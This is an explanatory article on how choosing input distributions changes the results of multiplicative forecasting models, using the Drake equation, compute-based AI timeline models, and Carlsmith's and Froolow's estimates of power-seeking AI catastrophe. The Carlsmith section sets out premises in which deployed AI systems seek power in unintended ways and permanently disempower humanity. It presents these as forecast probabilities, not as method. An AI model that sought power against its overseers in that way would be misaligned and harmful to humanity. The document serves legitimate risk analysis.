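# How the choice of input distributions changes the conclusions of multiplicative AI timeline models

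## What is a multiplicative timeline model?

A multiplicative timeline model makes a forecast about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by multiplying or dividing several uncertain inputs. Forecasters use such models to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, how fast it will improve afterwards, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. One common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another is transformative AI, which changes economies or societies at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. There are no past cases of either to count, so forecasters combine parts that they can estimate separately.

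### The Drake equation

The form is older than AI forecasting. In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake had to set the agenda for a three-day meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for extraterrestrial life. Drake (2010) recalled listing what the participants needed to know, then noticing that the topics were "utterly independent" and that their product was the number of civilisations astronomers could hope to detect. He wrote the result on the blackboard on the first morning:

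N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, and R* is the number of stars that form there each year. The next five terms are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fraction of those planets where life appears, the fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

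Fifty years later, in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Drake gave his own values: 10 stars a year, 0.8, 3, 1 for each of the next three terms, and 10,000 years for L. Their product is 240,000 civilisations. In the same interview he also took the product of the first six terms to be about 1, as it had been at Green Bank, and got 10,000. The two answers differ by a factor of 24, which is small compared with his range for L, "somewhere between 1 and a billion".

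### Chains of probabilities

AI forecasts of this form fall into two families. In one, the inputs are probabilities. The forecaster writes down steps that must all happen and gives each a conditional probability, which is its probability given that every earlier step has happened. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They ask whether AI will do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They list ten steps, from inventing suitable algorithms to avoiding wars, pandemics and depressions. They give the first step a 60% probability. They give the second, finding a way for machines to learn faster than people do, a 40% probability if the first happens, so the probability of both is 24%.

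The formula holds even when the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, and the second always happens if the first does. The chance of both is 50%, but a forecaster who multiplies the two unconditional probabilities gets 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this mistake by adjusting their estimates for a world already close to transformative AGI. They raised the risks of war and disruptive regulation, lowered the risk of natural pandemics, and assumed that chip factories would be built far faster than they are today.

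### Quantities and a threshold

In the other family, the inputs are quantities, such as dollars spent on training or calculations per dollar. The forecaster multiplies them, tracks the product over time, and finds the date when it crosses a threshold. Sarma and colleagues call the main examples compute-centric models, where "compute" is the field's term for computing power.

The product in question is usually effective compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so that a better algorithm counts as if it were extra hardware. Training compute is in turn the money spent multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Let E be today's effective compute and T the amount the milestone requires, and let spending, hardware and algorithms multiply effective compute each year by s, h and a. If those rates hold steady,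 then

years to the threshold = log(T / E) / log(s × h × a)

The logarithms reduce the effect of some errors. A tenfold error in T moves the date by 1.1 years if combined growth is 8 times a year, and by 3.3 years if it is 2 times a year. Researchers also disagree about how to estimate T. Older models based it on estimates of the computation in a human brain, while the AI Futures Project extrapolates from a benchmark of coding tasks.

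### Why forecasters break the question up

Each of Drake's factors became the topic of a session, and specialists in planets, biology and radio could argue about their own term without settling the rest. The astronomer Jill Tarter called the equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance", a line that *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) quotes with some approval. AI modellers give similar reasons for building their models. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hope their list of factors will be useful to people who reject their numbers, and they invite readers to substitute their own. The AI Futures Project says a quantitative model helps its authors see which arguments deserve the most attention.

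Breaking a question into factors also has drawbacks. Drake expected his answer to be only as good as the term he knew least about, because every factor has equal weight. Multiplying many probabilities also gives a low result, even when a reader might call each step likely. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and ten at 80% to 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a product of ten probabilities is almost certain to be low, and say that a sceptic should therefore check whether the list leaves out parallel routes to the same outcome.

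### Three factors by hand

To illustrate the statistical terms with invented numbers, suppose a milestone needs 4,096 times today's effective compute. That is about 3.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The simplest forecast uses point estimates, one number for each uncertain input. If spending, hardware and algorithms each double effective compute every year, together they multiply it by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 each year. Since 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096, the milestone arrives in four years. Sandberg and colleagues object that using point estimates implies complete certainty about every input.

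An input distribution avoids that claim by giving a probability for each possible value. Suppose each of the three growth factors is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, and the factors are independent, so learning the value of one would not change the forecaster's probabilities for the others. The 27 possible combinations are then equally probable.

| Combined growth per year | Combinations (of 27) | Years to the milestone |
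|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 | never |
| 2 times | 3 | 12 |
| 4 times | 6 | 6 |
| 8 times | 7 | 4 |
| 16 times | 6 | 3 |
| 32 times | 3 | 2.4 |
| 64 times | 1 | 2 |

The median growth, the middle value when the outcomes are sorted, is 8 times a year, and the median wait is four years, both the same as with point estimates. The mean, or average, growth is higher, at 12.7 times a year, because a few very large products pull it up. The waiting time has no finite mean, because one combination never reaches the milestone.

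Means and medians can differ by much more than this. Drake imagined that 99% of civilisations are detectable for 70 years and 1% for a billion years, which gives a median lifetime of 70 years and a mean of about ten million. He found it "intuitively offensive" that one unobserved group should dominate the result, so he turned to the geometric mean, an average taken on logarithms, which he said gives 10,000 years. The geometric mean of the mixture he had just described is about 83 years, so his figure of 10,000 must come from a different distribution of lifetimes.

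The example's results also depend on the inputs being independent. If one common cause, such as the level of investment, makes all three growth factors low, middling or high together, the inputs are correlated and only three combinations remain, with total growth by a factor of 1, 8 or 64 a year. The median wait is still four years, but the chance that the milestone never arrives rises from 1 in 27 to 1 in 3.

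Published models mostly use smooth curves instead of three values. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios between two bounds, so a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100, and values outside the bounds have zero probability. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so values near the middle of the curve are the most likely, and there is no upper limit.

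With a dozen such inputs there are too many combinations to list, so forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each input according to its probability distribution, runs the model on those values, records the output, and repeats the process with new draws. A reader could run the three-factor example with a die, counting 1 or 2 as low, 3 or 4 as middling and 5 or 6 as high. Throws of 2, 6 and 3 give growth factors of 1, 4 and 2, a product of 8 and a wait of four years. Throws of 5, 6 and 4 give a product of 32 and a wait of 2.4 years. After ten thousand rounds, the share of runs that reach the milestone within three years will typically be within half a percentage point of the exact figure, 10 in 27 or 37%. More rounds reduce this sampling error but don't correct a badly chosen input distribution.

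### A probability, a date and a distribution

There are several ways to summarize the forecast from one run of the example. The chance of reaching the milestone within five years is 63%, and the median wait is four years. The 10th percentile, the shortest wait by which at least a tenth of the probability has accumulated, is 2.4 years, and the 90th percentile is 12 years. A reader who sees only the median could easily miss the 1 in 27 chance of never reaching the milestone.

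Public discussion of AI timelines tends to settle on a single figure, while a fuller forecast gives a range of dates with probabilities. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay guide to one of the compute-centric models, describes hundreds of pages of technical reports as forecasting "one number", the year by which transformative AI will exist. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project instead gave his own timeline as a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. His median is five years after his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is more than fifty years after his median.

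Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose answers differed greatly depending on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year. The choice of milestone has an even larger effect. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in the same survey was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

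The output of a chain model is already a probability, so if the inputs are uncertain, a simulation returns a distribution over probabilities. One candidate for the headline probability, the figure people quote, is the arithmetic mean of that distribution. For example, someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20% should bet as if it were 11%, the mean of the two.

### Doubt about inputs and doubt about form

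The worked example so far covers only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of the inputs. A model can also have structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which steps or equations it should contain. Health researchers, who have used such models for longer, treat the two separately. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for that field, recommends running a model over a range of values to examine parameter uncertainty, and comparing models with different structures to examine structural uncertainty.

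The three-factor example assumes that growth rates stay constant. Suppose instead that spending stops growing after two years. At the middle values, effective compute grows 8 times a year for two years, reaching 64 times its starting level, and then 4 times a year for three more. The wait becomes five years rather than four. Running more Monte Carlo rounds on the original model would not reveal this possibility, because every round multiplies three constant growth rates. A modeller can turn this structural uncertainty into a parameter by adding the date when spending stops growing as an input, but only if they have thought of it.

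Dependence between inputs is hard to model in practice. *Economic analyses to support decisions about HPV vaccination*, a guide for vaccine modellers, explains that few modellers put distributions on all their inputs, partly because the values depend on one another in ways that take heavy computation to capture. Drawing each input separately is much easier, but it assumes that the inputs are independent, even if the modeller didn't intend that.

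Some forecasters use their own judgement to adjust a model's output for doubts about its structure. Lifland's timeline is later than his own model's output, and he gives unknown limitations and mistakes in the model as a main reason.

### The main models

The best-known model of the first family, besides Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step chain, is the one in Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report. It multiplies six conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2070.

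In the second family, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report sets its threshold by estimating how much computation it would take to train a human brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model adds a feedback loop in which AI takes over tasks in AI research and speeds up its own progress. GATE, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a similar mechanism with a model of the wider economy. Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion examines whether AI could keep improving its own software ever faster without additional computing power. The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. The AI Futures Model replaced that forecast in December 2025 and uses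 a single set of equations for both timelines and takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it.

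## What changes when an input becomes a distribution?

Replacing an input's point estimate with a distribution can shift the median of the product and raise the chance of crossing a threshold from almost zero to one in five, even when the mean stays the same. AI forecasts usually report a threshold probability, such as the chance of transformative AI by a given year, so this replacement can change the number they report.

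### The mean of a product

If two inputs X and Y are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means:

mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y)

To find the mean of the product, a forecaster multiplies each possible value of x × y by the probability of that pair and adds up the results. If x and y are independent, the probability of each pair is P(x) × P(y), so the total splits into a sum over x, which is the mean of x, times a sum over y, which is the mean of y. The argument works for any number of independent inputs and for distributions of any shape, but it fails if the inputs are correlated.

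Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. Both have a mean of 0.1, so point estimates give a product of 0.01. The four equally likely products are 0.0025, 0.0075, 0.0075 and 0.0225. Their mean is also 0.01, but their median is 0.0075 and three of the four are below the mean. If an event happens whenever the product is at least 0.009, its probability is 100% with the point estimates and 25% with the distributions.

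A forecaster who widens an input has to decide what to hold fixed, such as its median or its mean. In the earlier three-factor example, each growth factor had a median of 2 but a mean of 2⅓, so mean growth was above 8 times a year. If the factors had been spread around a mean of 2 instead, mean growth would have stayed at 8.

### Nine uncertain factors

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord applied this arithmetic to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of another civilisation in a galaxy with so many stars. They argue that the puzzle comes largely from putting point estimates into the Drake equation.

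They begin with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, so the natural point estimate is 0.1. Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is

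(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

When "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" drew each factor at random from its range instead of using a point estimate, the galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time. The point estimates had understated the probability of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

The expected number of civilisations, averaged over the draws, is still 100, as the product rule requires, but the median draw gives only about 9. The average is much higher than the median because in rare draws most of the factors land near 0.2 and the expected number can reach tens of thousands. In about a quarter of draws, the expected number is below 1. If N is the expected number for a given draw, the chance of an empty galaxy is roughly e⁻ᴺ, which is 37% when N is 1 and less than 0.01% when N is 10. The overall probability of an empty galaxy therefore depends on how often N is small,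 which is hard to infer from the average of N.

### Adding spreads on a log scale

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since log(X × Y) = log X + log Y. When independent quantities are added, their variances add too. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread; about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre. For independent inputs with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measured in orders of magnitude, the product has a standard deviation of

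σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

Division works the same way. Log(X / Y) is log X − log Y, and subtracting an uncertain quantity increases the variance by as much as adding it would.

Each factor in the toy model has a standard deviation of 0.434 orders of magnitude. For nine independent factors, the formula gives a combined standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviations would add up to 3.9 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 8,000. Independent errors partly cancel, but the total uncertainty still grows with every uncertain input.

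Because the formula squares each spread, the widest input contributes disproportionately to the spread of the product. Suppose nine inputs each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a tenth has a standard deviation of 1. The product then has a standard deviation of 1.17. Knowing the nine exactly would reduce it only to 1, while knowing the tenth exactly would reduce it to 0.6.

If there are many inputs and none dominates, the logarithm of their product tends towards a bell curve, so the product is close to lognormal. Sandberg and colleagues note that their version of the Drake equation doesn't meet these conditions well, because it has only seven factors and one is extremely uncertain.

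### The Drake equation with distributions

Sandberg and colleagues based the uncertainty in their first full analysis on published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. These estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. They split the estimates into their factors and ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew a published value for each factor separately. Separate draws remove the correlation that arises when optimists choose high values for every factor and pessimists choose low ones.

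For the second analysis, they chose the distributions themselves, all log-uniform except the one for the fraction of habitable planets where life appears. They calculate that fraction from a rate, the expected number of times life begins on a planet while it is habitable, and give the rate a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They justify this spread by citing uncertainty about how much of a planet's surface or ocean could host the chemistry (20 orders of magnitude), how long the conditions last (3), and above all how fast the reactions run. The last column below follows from their ranges.

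| Input | Range | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 0.58 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Rate at which life begins | median 1, no bounds | 50 |
| Fraction developing intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Fraction detectable | 0.01 to 1 | 0.58 |
| Years detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 2.3 |

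The six log-uniform inputs have a combined standard deviation of 2.6 orders of magnitude. The origin-of-life input alone has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and including the other six raises the total to only 50.07.

Sandberg and colleagues count humanity as alone in the galaxy when N is below 1, and alone in the observable universe when N is below 10⁻¹⁰.

| Source of the distributions | Mean N | Median N | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
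|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' judgement | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

The 52% is roughly the sum of two contributions. In the half of the draws where the rate is above 1, the fraction of habitable planets with life is close to its maximum of 1. The other six factors alone then bring N below 1 about a tenth of the time, which contributes 5 percentage points. In the other half, the rate is usually so low that no plausible values of the other factors can bring N up to 1, which contributes about 47 points.

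The origin-of-life factor accounts for almost all of the result. With every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, the probability that we are alone is still 41% for the galaxy and 32% for the observable universe. Raising the median rate at which life originates by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference, because that shift is only a fifth of the standard deviation.

New evidence also shifts the widest input the most. When Sandberg and colleagues update on the absence of visible aliens, their median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which kind of evidence they count. Their median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime falls by at most a factor of 2.

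### Objections and replies

The most direct criticism is that the distribution for the origin of life is implausibly wide. Lumina, a modelling software company, makes this criticism in *Where is everybody?*, an article written for a project on modelling AI risk. It points out that the distribution puts most of its weight on two extremes, with life on almost every habitable planet or on almost none. When Lumina rebuilt the calculation with a fixed 16% of planets instead, the chance of being alone in the galaxy fell to 17%. A less extreme distribution averaging about 9% gave 23%. Lumina still accepts the paper's main conclusion, because even at these probabilities an empty sky would not be surprising.

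Lumina tried to reproduce the paper's numbers but got 48% for the galaxy instead of 52%, and couldn't find the reason in the original code. Units probably explain the difference. Lumina's formula applies the spread of 50 to natural logarithms, which makes it about 22 orders of magnitude. In the model, a spread of 22 orders of magnitude gives about 48% for the galaxy and 27% for the observable universe, while a spread of 50 gives about 52% and 39%. The galaxy figure hardly changes because its threshold is close to the middle of the distribution. The threshold for the observable universe is ten orders of magnitude lower, so its figure depends more on the spread.

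In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) raise a different objection, that the model leaves out the evidence that humanity exists. They reject the usual view, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, that our existence cannot tell us how common life is because observers always find themselves on a planet where life began, however rare life is. They argue that we should ask how probable our existence was beforehand, just as we would judge whether a coin is fair after a run of heads by asking how probable the run was before the tosses. They therefore discard all draws that gave the observable universe less than a 5% chance of producing any civilisation. In their re-estimate, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls from 48% to 32%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 26% to 2.4%.

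Baak and Snoek acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute their premise. Balbi and Lingam (2023) are more cautious in *Beyond Mediocrity*. They find that a single known case only weakly constrains the probability of life starting on a suitable planet, and that the prior, the distribution someone holds before seeing the evidence, influences the answer most. If Baak and Snoek are right, the paper's claim about the observable universe largely fails, but a 32% chance of an empty galaxy is still far larger than 10⁻⁴⁴.

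In an FAQ about the paper, Sandberg and colleagues respond to the objection "garbage in, garbage out". They agree that published guesses are too optimistic and too narrow. They say this makes their first analysis conservative, because even those guesses leave a large chance that we are alone. They also say that correlations between the factors are unlikely to overturn the result.

A reader commenting on a forum copy of Lumina's article thought the paper avoided the real dispute. Some astronomers argue for high factor values and others for low ones. Someone who gave each camp a 50% chance of being right could report a substantial chance that we are alone without settling the dispute. Another reader replied that nobody has shown that all the factors must be high, and that the paper claims less than people who say they know the answer. Both points seem right. The calculation shows what follows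 from admitting uncertainty, but the probability of being alone depends on how wide the chosen distributions are and where they are centred.

### A ten-year forecast with distributions

The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose a milestone needs 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI developers have today, and effective compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (about fourfold) a year. With point estimates, the wait is 6 / 0.6 = 10 years, so the chance of arrival within five years is zero.

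Now give the gap and the growth rate independent lognormal distributions with medians of 6 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.212 on a base-10 log scale. One standard deviation is then a factor of 1.63, so the gap has about a two-thirds chance of being between 3.7 and 9.8 orders of magnitude, and the growth rate of being between 0.37 and 0.98 a year. The wait is also lognormal, with a standard deviation of

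√(0.212² + 0.212²) = 0.30

which is a factor of two. Its median is still 10 years. Five years is half the median, almost exactly one standard deviation below it on the log scale, and a bell curve has 16% of its area below that point. The forecaster hasn't learned anything new about AI or moved either central estimate, but the chance of arrival within five years has gone from zero to about one in six.

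The mean wait rises to about 12.7 years, because slow growth can add decades while fast growth can save at most ten years. The mean gap divided by the mean growth rate is still exactly 10, but this understates the mean wait because the mean of 1 / rate is larger than 1 divided by the mean rate. The wait is the gap multiplied by 1 / rate, so by the product rule its mean is the mean gap (6.76) times the mean of 1 / rate (1.88), or about 12.7 years.

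### The pull towards 50%

For any lognormal wait with median m and standard deviation σ,

P(wait < t) = Φ((log t − log m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. Widening the distribution increases σ and brings the fraction in the brackets closer to zero, and Φ(0) is 50%. So widening around a fixed median moves a threshold probability towards 50%, from either side. Low probabilities rise and high ones fall.

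| Standard deviation of the wait | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point estimates) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 years |
| 0.15 | 0.02% | 2% | 98% | 10.6 years |
| 0.30 | 4% | 16% | 84% | 12.7 years |
| 0.60 | 19% | 31% | 69% | 26 years |

In Lumina's tests, replacing point estimates with distributions raised the chance of being alone in the galaxy under one model and lowered it under another. Besides the lognormal rate, Lumina tested a second model of the origin of life from the paper, which multiplies three log-uniform inputs and makes life extremely rare at its median. With medians as point estimates, the chance of being alone was 0% in the first model and 100% in the second. With full distributions, it was 48% in the first and 84% in the second.

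Whether more uncertainty makes short timelines more or less likely therefore depends on the forecaster's median. Widening the input distributions raises the chance of arrival within five years if the median is ten years away, but lowers it if the median is three years away.

The rule can fail if the forecaster holds the mean fixed instead. Suppose N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy, has a lognormal distribution with a mean of 100. With no spread, N is certainly above 1. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, keeping the mean at 100 requires a median of about 0.0025, and the probability that N is below 1 rises to 90%, well past 50%. When a modeller reports only that the inputs have "wide uncertainty", readers can't tell whether they were spread around a mean or a median.

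### Same percentiles, different tails

People who supply input distributions often give a 10th and a 90th percentile and let the modeller choose a curve that fits. In the ten-year example, the lognormal wait has 10th and 90th percentiles of 4.1 and 24.2 years. A log-uniform distribution with the same two percentiles runs from 3.3 to 30.2 years.

| Arrival within | Lognormal | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
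| 2 years | 1% | 0% |
| 3 years | 4% | 0% |
| 5 years | 16% | 19% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 84% | 81% |
| 50 years | 99% | 100% |

The two curves are close through the middle, where they share the same percentiles. The log-uniform gives slightly more probability than the lognormal at five years, but none at three.

Multiplying inputs softens these abrupt cut-offs. If the modeller gives the gap and the growth rate separate log-uniform distributions, matching each input's 10th and 90th percentiles, the shortest possible wait is 2.1 years and the chance of waiting three years or less is 2.6%. The probability falls gradually towards that minimum because very short waits need both inputs to be near their most favourable limits.

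Astrobiologists have had similar trouble choosing priors for how easily life begins. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) finds that results from the commonly used power-law priors, a family that includes the log-uniform, depend strongly on arbitrary choices of their bounds. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) applies a log-uniform distribution to the ratio between the rates at which civilisations appear and die out. Because the range of possible ratios is so wide, this choice puts almost all the probability on a cosmos that is nearly empty or nearly full, which its user may not intend. According to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), an earlier conclusion about how soon life appeared on Earth was driven largely by an unintentionally informative prior.

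Tails matter most for near dates because only an extreme combination of inputs produces an early arrival. To reach the milestone in three years rather than ten, the gap has to be smaller and growth faster by a combined factor of 3.3, for example a gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude and growth of 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. Small changes in the assumed spread therefore have large proportional effects on the chance of early arrival. Raising the standard deviation of the wait from 0.30 to 0.35 (in log10 units) increases the chance of arrival within five years from 16% to 20%, within three years from 4% to 7%, and within two years from 1% to 2.3%.

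The late tail is just as uncertain on a log scale, but it has less effect on commonly quoted figures. The lognormal gives a 96% chance of arrival within 33 years and the log-uniform gives 100%, and few readers would treat those as different forecasts. Within three years, the lognormal gives 4% and the log-uniform gives 0%, so the choice determines whether the forecast treats early arrival as a small risk or as impossible. Evidence rarely settles which distribution is right, because a forecaster who can defend a 10th percentile from past trends usually has little evidence about the 1st.

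## Does uncertainty about each step lower the estimated risk?

When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, replacing those probabilities with distributions can make most of the simulated risks much smaller than the original estimate. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) used this effect to argue that the risk of AI catastrophe was about 1.6%, whereas multiplying typical estimates gave 18.7%. Most of that reduction came from how Froolow averaged the results, and some of the rest came from mixing different people's estimates. Uncertainty about the steps doesn't change the betting probability if their probabilities vary independently, but raises it if they tend to be high or low together.

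### Carlsmith's six premises

Froolow built on a model by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

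Carlsmith split the question of whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk into six premises and gave each a conditional probability. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Carlsmith reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

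| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
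| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith didn't give the third premise a higher probability because he couldn't tell how hard it would be to make a system behave well in the circumstances it would actually meet, rather than in every conceivable one. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the loss of all human control. He added a percentage point or two to the product for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and he presented the same argument again in 2025.

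With low-end values for every premise, Carlsmith's product was about 1%, and with high-end values it was about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". When he drew each premise from a distribution, the range narrowed, because independent draws rarely put all six premises at the high end at once. He warned that this sampling "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations". He also worried that his own numbers might treat the premises as less connected than they are, because people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the original, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

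### Froolow's survey

Froolow wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI was developed. The fund said that an estimate as low as 3% would change its plans considerably. Froolow searched for other step-by-step models and found only ten reviews of Carlsmith's report, all of which kept his premises but changed the numbers.

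To get estimates that matched the fund's question, Froolow surveyed readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey took the invention of AGI as given and set no deadline. It also added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately orders an AI to cause a catastrophe.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
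|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
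| Product of the steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

All of these figures except the products are geometric means of odds. To compute one, a forecaster converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. Since a probability of 100% has infinite odds, Froolow changed answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%.

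### Five thousand synthetic forecasts

Froolow then copied the method that Sandberg and colleagues used on published values for the Drake equation. The computer took the first step's probability from one randomly chosen respondent, the second step's from another, and so on, then multiplied the six probabilities. It did this 5,000 times. About half of these synthetic forecasts gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The arithmetic mean was about 9.6%, and the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

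Low answers have so much influence because later steps cannot raise the product. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the product stays at 1.3% even if the sixth step is certain. In a sum, a high value would offset a low one, and Froolow thinks people wrongly apply that intuition to products.

When Froolow used only the self-described experts' estimates, or modified estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the synthetic forecasts fell below 3%, somewhat fewer than before. The unmodified estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers gave a similarly lopsided distribution. Froolow also varied each of Carlsmith's own six numbers by no more than 1%, and the simulation returned almost exactly Carlsmith's original answer, so the method doesn't produce a low result when the inputs are narrow. Merging the six steps into four removed the most extreme forecasts, those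 near one in a million, but had little effect on the geometric mean.

The headline estimate did change when Froolow, at a reader's suggestion, dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The distribution stayed lopsided, but very low risks became less common. An estimate this sensitive to extreme answers is weak support for the claim that most experts overestimate the risk by almost a factor of ten.

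### Which average to bet on

Someone who doesn't know which of several possible worlds is real should bet according to the arithmetic mean of the risks, weighted by the probability of each world. If Froolow's results are read as chances of being in different worlds, the overall risk can't be 1.6%, because a 5% chance of being in a world where the risk is at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points by itself.

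A reader who worked for the foundation behind the contest made the same point with coins. A fair coin decides which of two biased coins to toss next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, so the chance that the second toss is heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, which can't be right because the two chances must add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem. The odds of heads are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, and their geometric mean is 1 to 1, or 50%.

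The same reader then offered a less symmetrical case. The player tosses a fair coin and a biased one, and wins only if both land heads. The biased coin lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and both versions are equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of these chances is 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a 9% chance. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. In 400 games, 200 with each version of the biased coin, the player can expect 2 wins with the first version and 98 with the second. The 100 wins bring in $8,000 and the 300 losses cost $6,000, an average profit of $5 a game. Someone who used the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 a game and would refuse to play.

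Applying this reasoning to Carlsmith's sensitivity test makes uncertainty look more worrying. Someone who thought his 1%, 5% and 40% were equally likely to be the true risk should bet as if it were their average, about 15%, which is three times the middle figure.

### When the geometric mean makes sense

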